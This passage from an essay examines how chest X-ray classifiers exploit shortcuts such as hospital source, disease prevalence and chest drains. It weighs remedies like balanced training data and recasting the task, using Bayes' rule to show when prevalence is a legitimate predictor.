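The balanced set produced the worst result on pooled images and the best on images from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise, since only 39 images there showed pneumonia, but we would expect this pattern if the networks were using the hospital an image came from to predict pneumonia. Removing the metal token would not have been enough to hide the hospital. In a sample of NIH images divided into 49 regions, about 36 regions on average were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

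Cooke and colleagues separated diseases from one another by training a network on real X-rays and edited copies. Its AUC rose by 3–19% on new images from the two collections they used for internal testing, and by 1–11% for five of six diseases on images from elsewhere. However, each edited copy had only one added disease, so the network learned a new, weaker shortcut, underestimating a second disease when one was already present.

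DeGrave and colleagues also recommend better data, and they suggest changing the task, for instance by having the network rate how much evidence of COVID-19 an X-ray shows. These ratings would vary among the positive images, so the network could no longer predict every label from an image's source alone.

### Choosing by performance

An engineer could choose among these repairs without a theory of content, but would need to know where the classifier will run and what its users want from it. The results in the table favour the balanced data for a hospital in Indiana, but favour keeping the imbalance for a service that handles only pooled images from Mount Sinai and NIH, with their present rates of pneumonia.

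Accepting a description also doesn't commit anyone to the repair it suggests. Someone who thinks the old output was about hospitals may still want a pneumonia detector, and would then collect the same balanced data as someone who thinks it was wrong about pneumonia. As with retraining the last layer, the first would say that training replaced a concept and the second that it corrected an error, but the parameters and test results would be the same.

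Performance scores can still mislead the engineer. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals too. If either correlates with COVID-19 at both the training hospitals and the new ones, a classifier can pass an external test by using it. The engineer therefore needs to find out which features drive the output and whether their link with the disease will last. These are causal questions, so people who disagree about the content of the classifier's concept can agree on the answers.

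### When the proxy is a legitimate predictor

Doctors use prevalence too, and they are right to. Suppose a certain shadow on the lungs is five times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. By Bayes' rule,

odds after seeing the shadow = odds before × 5.

At Mount Sinai, where the pneumonia rate is 34.2%, the shadow raises the probability of pneumonia to 72%. At NIH, where the rate is 1.2%, the shadow raises the probability to only 6%. A network that scores the same shadow higher at Mount Sinai is doing what a good doctor would do, and its AUC of 0.931 is a real achievement for that mixture of patients. Dretske's standard doesn't help us criticise the network, since a doctor who reasons this way doesn't know that the patient has pneumonia either.

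Part of the problem is that the doctor may not realise the score already includes prevalence. The odds of pneumonia are about 43 times as high at Mount Sinai as at NIH. If the network has adjusted for this difference and the doctor adjusts for it again, it grows to a factor of about 1,800. The doctor can also revise an estimate when the patients change, whereas the network keeps using the old rates until someone retrains it. The rates may also be misleading. Zech and colleagues say their Mount Sinai labels counted an X-ray as positive even when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility, so some of the difference between the hospitals may come from the labelling.

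These problems are a reason to restate the task. The network could report how strongly the lungs alone support a diagnosis of pneumonia, and the doctor could then take the current local rate of pneumonia into account. Developers would still need balanced data to train the network. This recommendation depends on how doctors would use the score, not on what the old output meant.

A proxy can also predict a disease at almost any hospital and still be of little use for diagnosis. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so a drain on an X-ray is good evidence of the condition. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite an earlier network with an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. In their own tests of classifiers built on MedCLIP, a newer medical model, the two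 scores were closer, at 0.840 and 0.812, though some images labelled as having no drain did contain one. Zech and colleagues point out that a detector that relies on drains could miss collapsed lungs in an emergency department, where patients have not yet been treated. It would mostly detect the condition in patients whose doctors had already diagnosed it.
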